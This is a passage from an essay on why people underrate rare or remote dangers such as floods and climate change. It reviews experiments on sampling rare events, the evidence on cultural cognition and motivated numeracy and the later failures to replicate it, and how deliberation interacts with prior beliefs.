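The choice in the first row most resembles a danger. In that choice, students who had sampled were twice as likely to risk the large loss as those who had read about it. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Only 25 people in each group made each choice, but the differences are large.

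The students typically clicked 15 times, about seven per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took that gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

The arithmetic of small samples explains much of this. If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in each trial, the chance that it is absent from ten independent trials is

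0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose 1,000 scattered households each face a 5 per cent chance of a flood every year. After ten years, about 599 have never had one, 315 have had one and 86 have had two or more. The average is half a flood per household, which matches the 5 per cent yearly chance. But no household would estimate 5 per cent from its own record, which shows a rate of either zero or at least 10 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of households have no flood in ten years.

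A family that has never been flooded could therefore underestimate the risk without reasoning badly. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that unrepresentative samples could explain Hertwig and colleagues' result without any further tendency to give rare events too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that such a tendency exists beyond sampling error. One possible cause is that people give recent events more weight. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of each student's samples predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. A rare event usually hasn't happened recently, so people who favour recent events will usually underrate it, but overrate it just after it has happened.

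Rare events probably don't fully explain why people choose differently when they sample outcomes than when they read the odds. Weber reports an experiment with two colleagues in which people chose between a certain 9 dollars and a 90% chance of 10 dollars. Only 24% took the certain sum after sampling cards from two decks, compared with 72% of those who saw the odds as pie charts. When the choice was between a certain dollar and an even chance of 2 dollars, 58% took the certain dollar after sampling, compared with 24% of those who saw pie charts. This gap of 34 points ran in the opposite direction, although the gamble involved no rare event.

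Both Weber and Hertwig's group use vaccination as an example from outside the laboratory. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common combined vaccine, while a doctor remembers thousands of children who were fine. The doctor is usually less worried, but Weber notes that doctors also have public health to consider.

A decade without floods is a small sample, and it comes from a climate that has since changed. Even a farmer who remembered fifty harvests perfectly would need more than experience to judge the next fifty. In *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks*, Botzen, Thepaut and Banerjee (2025) say that people prepare too little when no disaster has happened recently, partly because they underestimate unlikely disasters. They add that living through a disaster may make people want more protection, or may convince them that another isn't due for a while.

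### The side effects of frightening people

One remedy for people's lack of alarm is to create it, for example by simulating what warming would do to a place they love. Weber thought this was promising but warned of two side effects.

People may have a limited capacity for worry. In an experiment by James Hansen and colleagues, Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after receiving a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed. People may also stop after one precaution. In the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. Weber suggested that the first step removes the worry, whether or not it removes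 much of the danger. If people are made to worry as much as the estimated risk warrants, their worry may therefore fade long before the risk does.

Weber also hoped that better education in science and statistics would bring at least some of the public closer to the scientists' view. Otherwise, people would eventually learn from worsening weather, perhaps too late.

### Do people who are good with numbers worry more?

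The hope that education would help can be tested. If people underrate climate change because they can't follow the evidence, those who understand science and numbers best should be the most concerned.

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 to 10. They also answered questions about basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 mathematical problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy.

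Values made far more difference. The researchers measured whether people favoured clear social ranks or equality, and whether they thought individuals should look after themselves or society should look after everyone. Those who favoured rank and self-reliance ("hierarchical individualists") rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility ("egalitarian communitarians") rated it at 7.4. People with higher combined scores for science and numeracy were less concerned if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12) and more concerned if they were egalitarian communitarians (0.08). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among people with the highest scores, and this was also true for nuclear power.

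The survey is strong evidence that skill with numbers doesn't close the gap in concern between the two groups, and weaker evidence that it widens the gap. Within each group, numeracy accounts for only about 1% of the variation in concern. Numerate people may also differ in other ways, for instance by following the news more closely and so knowing better what their own side thinks.

The survey's ratings are closer to an estimate of risk than to fear, which was Weber's subject. Someone can rate the risk of climate change 8 out of 10 without feeling afraid. Kahan and colleagues accept that people may also feel little about dangers that seem remote.

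### Loyalty or error?

Kahan and colleagues attribute the division to what they call cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither person's beliefs can noticeably affect the climate, so both have more to gain from agreeing with their friends than from being right.

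Kahan's group therefore disagrees with Cass Sunstein, who argued that strong emotion causes probability neglect. In the view they attribute to Sunstein and others, the public relies on quick intuition, which exaggerates vivid dangers such as terrorism and plays down abstract ones such as climate change. By this account, people who can't assess the science themselves use another shortcut and follow their group. Kahan and colleagues replied that people who can assess it should then depend on their group less, but the survey suggested the opposite.

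Kahan, Peters and colleagues went further in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), calling such beliefs "expressively rational" because they serve a person's interest in showing loyalty. Sunstein proposed giving more authority to expert regulators insulated from politics. Kahan's group would instead try to keep factual questions from becoming markers of identity, since people usually follow good evidence on questions that are not tied to identity, such as those about antibiotics.

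Sunstein and Kahan's group are partly answering different questions. A belief can be useful to the person who holds it and still be false, and Kahan's group agree that a society whose members all reason this way will handle its dangers badly. Sunstein can therefore still call the estimate an error. Kahan's group deny that more careful thought would remove the error, and whether they are right depends on whether people use careful thought to defend their group.

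### Skin cream and gun control

To find out, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary experiment. One version was about a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. The percentages show that patients did better without the cream, but at a glance it seems to work because 223 is the largest number. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

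Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen, and the researchers again swapped the headings for some people.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Numeracy helped with the skin cream problem, which 75% of the most numerate tenth got right. With the gun ban, it helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who had solved seven of the numeracy problems with people who had solved three. When the correct answer suited their politics, the higher scorers were more likely to be right, by 21 percentage points among conservative Republicans and 32 among liberal Democrats. When it did not, the differences were only 3 and 11 points, which could be due to chance.

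As a result, the more numerate were more divided. Among them, people whose politics suited the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to give it than people whose politics didn't, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike their first impression, an effect they called motivated numeracy.

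The evidence was thin for this finding, which would challenge the hope that deliberation corrects intuition. The 20-point difference, between 45 and 25 points, had a margin of error of 16 points either way. Only about 110 people were in the most numerate tenth, and dividing them among four tables and two political sides leaves roughly 14 in each group. The statistical model used everyone's answers, but its estimates for highly numerate people still depended heavily on those 110 or so people.

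### Repeating the experiment

Later experiments have mostly failed to find motivated numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), found that politics biased people's answers but did not find a stronger bias in more numerate people. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group Kahan belongs to, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a far larger test by Persson and colleagues with about 3,000 people, found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) also reports failing to find the effect. One independent team did find it, in Australia.

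Kahan and Peters had objected that small convenience samples might miss the effect because they don't represent ordinary Americans. In response, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They used the numbers from the original study and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

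Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, politics even appeared to affect the more numerate half less, shifting their accuracy by about 2 points, compared with about 19 points for the less numerate half, though this difference was not quite significant.

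This evidence is much stronger than the original experiment's. People do misread figures in favour of their own side, but being good with numbers doesn't seem to make this worse, and it helps them reach the right answer even when they won't like it. Political bias doesn't always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* used similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns with 1,114 people and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

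*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that people's attitudes biased how they read climate data. More numerate people made smaller errors overall. The study did not detect an effect of numeracy on how far people's errors leaned towards their own views, but it could not rule one out.

### What happens when people think about climate arguments

If numerate people don't twist the figures, as the failed replications suggest, something else must explain why they were more divided over the climate in the 2012 survey. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) suspected that the explanation was people's existing beliefs. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to doubt that humans are warming the planet, but most Republicans in their samples accepted that humans are. A study that records only people's party can therefore mistake the influence of their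 beliefs for the influence of party loyalty.

In two studies, 1,007 and 1,266 Americans rated their agreement with six short arguments, three supporting the scientific consensus on climate change and three disputing it. Some had 28 seconds for each argument, about the average time needed to read one, while remembering a pattern of dots. The rest had no time limit.

Time to think made people's judgements of the sceptical arguments fit their existing beliefs more closely. It lowered agreement with these arguments by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who accepted human-caused climate change. Among people who rejected it, agreement rose by 13 points in the first study and 10 in the second. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, deliberation did not increase the effect of party. Republicans who accepted climate change became less receptive to the sceptical arguments,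 by about 6 points, while those who rejected it became about 14 points more receptive.

Deliberation had no detectable effect on responses to the arguments supporting the consensus. Bago and colleagues suggest that people already knew these arguments and had a ready answer. In a further survey, they found that deliberation strengthened the influence of prior beliefs most for the least familiar arguments.

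Relying on a prior belief can be reasonable. Someone who has read for years that the planet is warming should probably suspect a single article that denies it. A person who has read the opposite for years will reason the same way and reach the wrong conclusion. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit people who are merely rationalising, and that party loyalty may have shaped the prior beliefs, for example through people's choice of news. Their experiments undermine the idea that thinking harder about the climate directly strengthens partisanship. But they also give little reason to expect deliberation alone to correct people's estimates, since it moved those who were wrong further from the evidence.

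### Did natural selection leave the alarm out?

Weber proposed that people evolved quick emotional reactions to the immediate dangers of early human life, and that complex, delayed dangers do not trigger these reactions. This is a plausible form of mismatch, and it is compatible with the smoke detector principle, since an antelope must hear a noise before it can overreact to it. But none of the evidence about climate change tests Weber's explanation against others.

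Lack of experience could produce the same calm. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, students underrated a rare loss of 64 cents, which has nothing to do with ancestral danger. The researchers point out that bumblebees also underrate rare events when foraging for nectar, apparently because they remember only a few recent flowers. Any animal that learns from small samples will tend to be calm about disasters it hasn't experienced, regardless of which fears it evolved.

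Cost is another explanation, at least for inaction. By the antelope's rule, an action that removes only a fraction e of the harm is worthwhile when p × L × e > C. Suppose C is 1, L is 100 and one household's sacrifice prevents a thousandth of the harm. The probability of disaster would then have to exceed 10, which is impossible, since no probability is greater than 1. A household that cared only about its own losses would do nothing even if it was certain of catastrophe and terrified of it. (The calculation is different for a government, whose actions can prevent much more of the harm.)

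The sacrifice also comes now and the benefit much later. People are often impatient in such choices, but Weber describes an experiment in which they became much less impatient when asked to think of reasons for waiting before reasons for not waiting.

Political differences are even harder to explain by evolution alone. A fear system that all humans share can't by itself explain why one group of Americans rated climate change at 3.15 and another at 7.4. Nuclear power is also a problem for the evolutionary account. It is a modern danger, yet Kahan and colleagues' participants gave it an average risk rating of 6.1, slightly above the 5.7 they gave climate change. Weber can answer that a reactor accident is sudden, catastrophic and beyond people's control. If that explains the rating, these features matter more than the danger's age, and people may have learned to fear them.

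Researchers could separate these explanations by describing an ancient danger, such as famine, and a modern one, such as the failure of a power grid, to people who have experienced neither. Each danger could be due next week or in thirty years, with the same probability and number of deaths. If delay reduced fear equally for both, the calm would come from the delay and not from the danger's novelty. If people feared the famine more at both dates, Weber's view would gain support, although they might have learned that fear from history lessons and the news.
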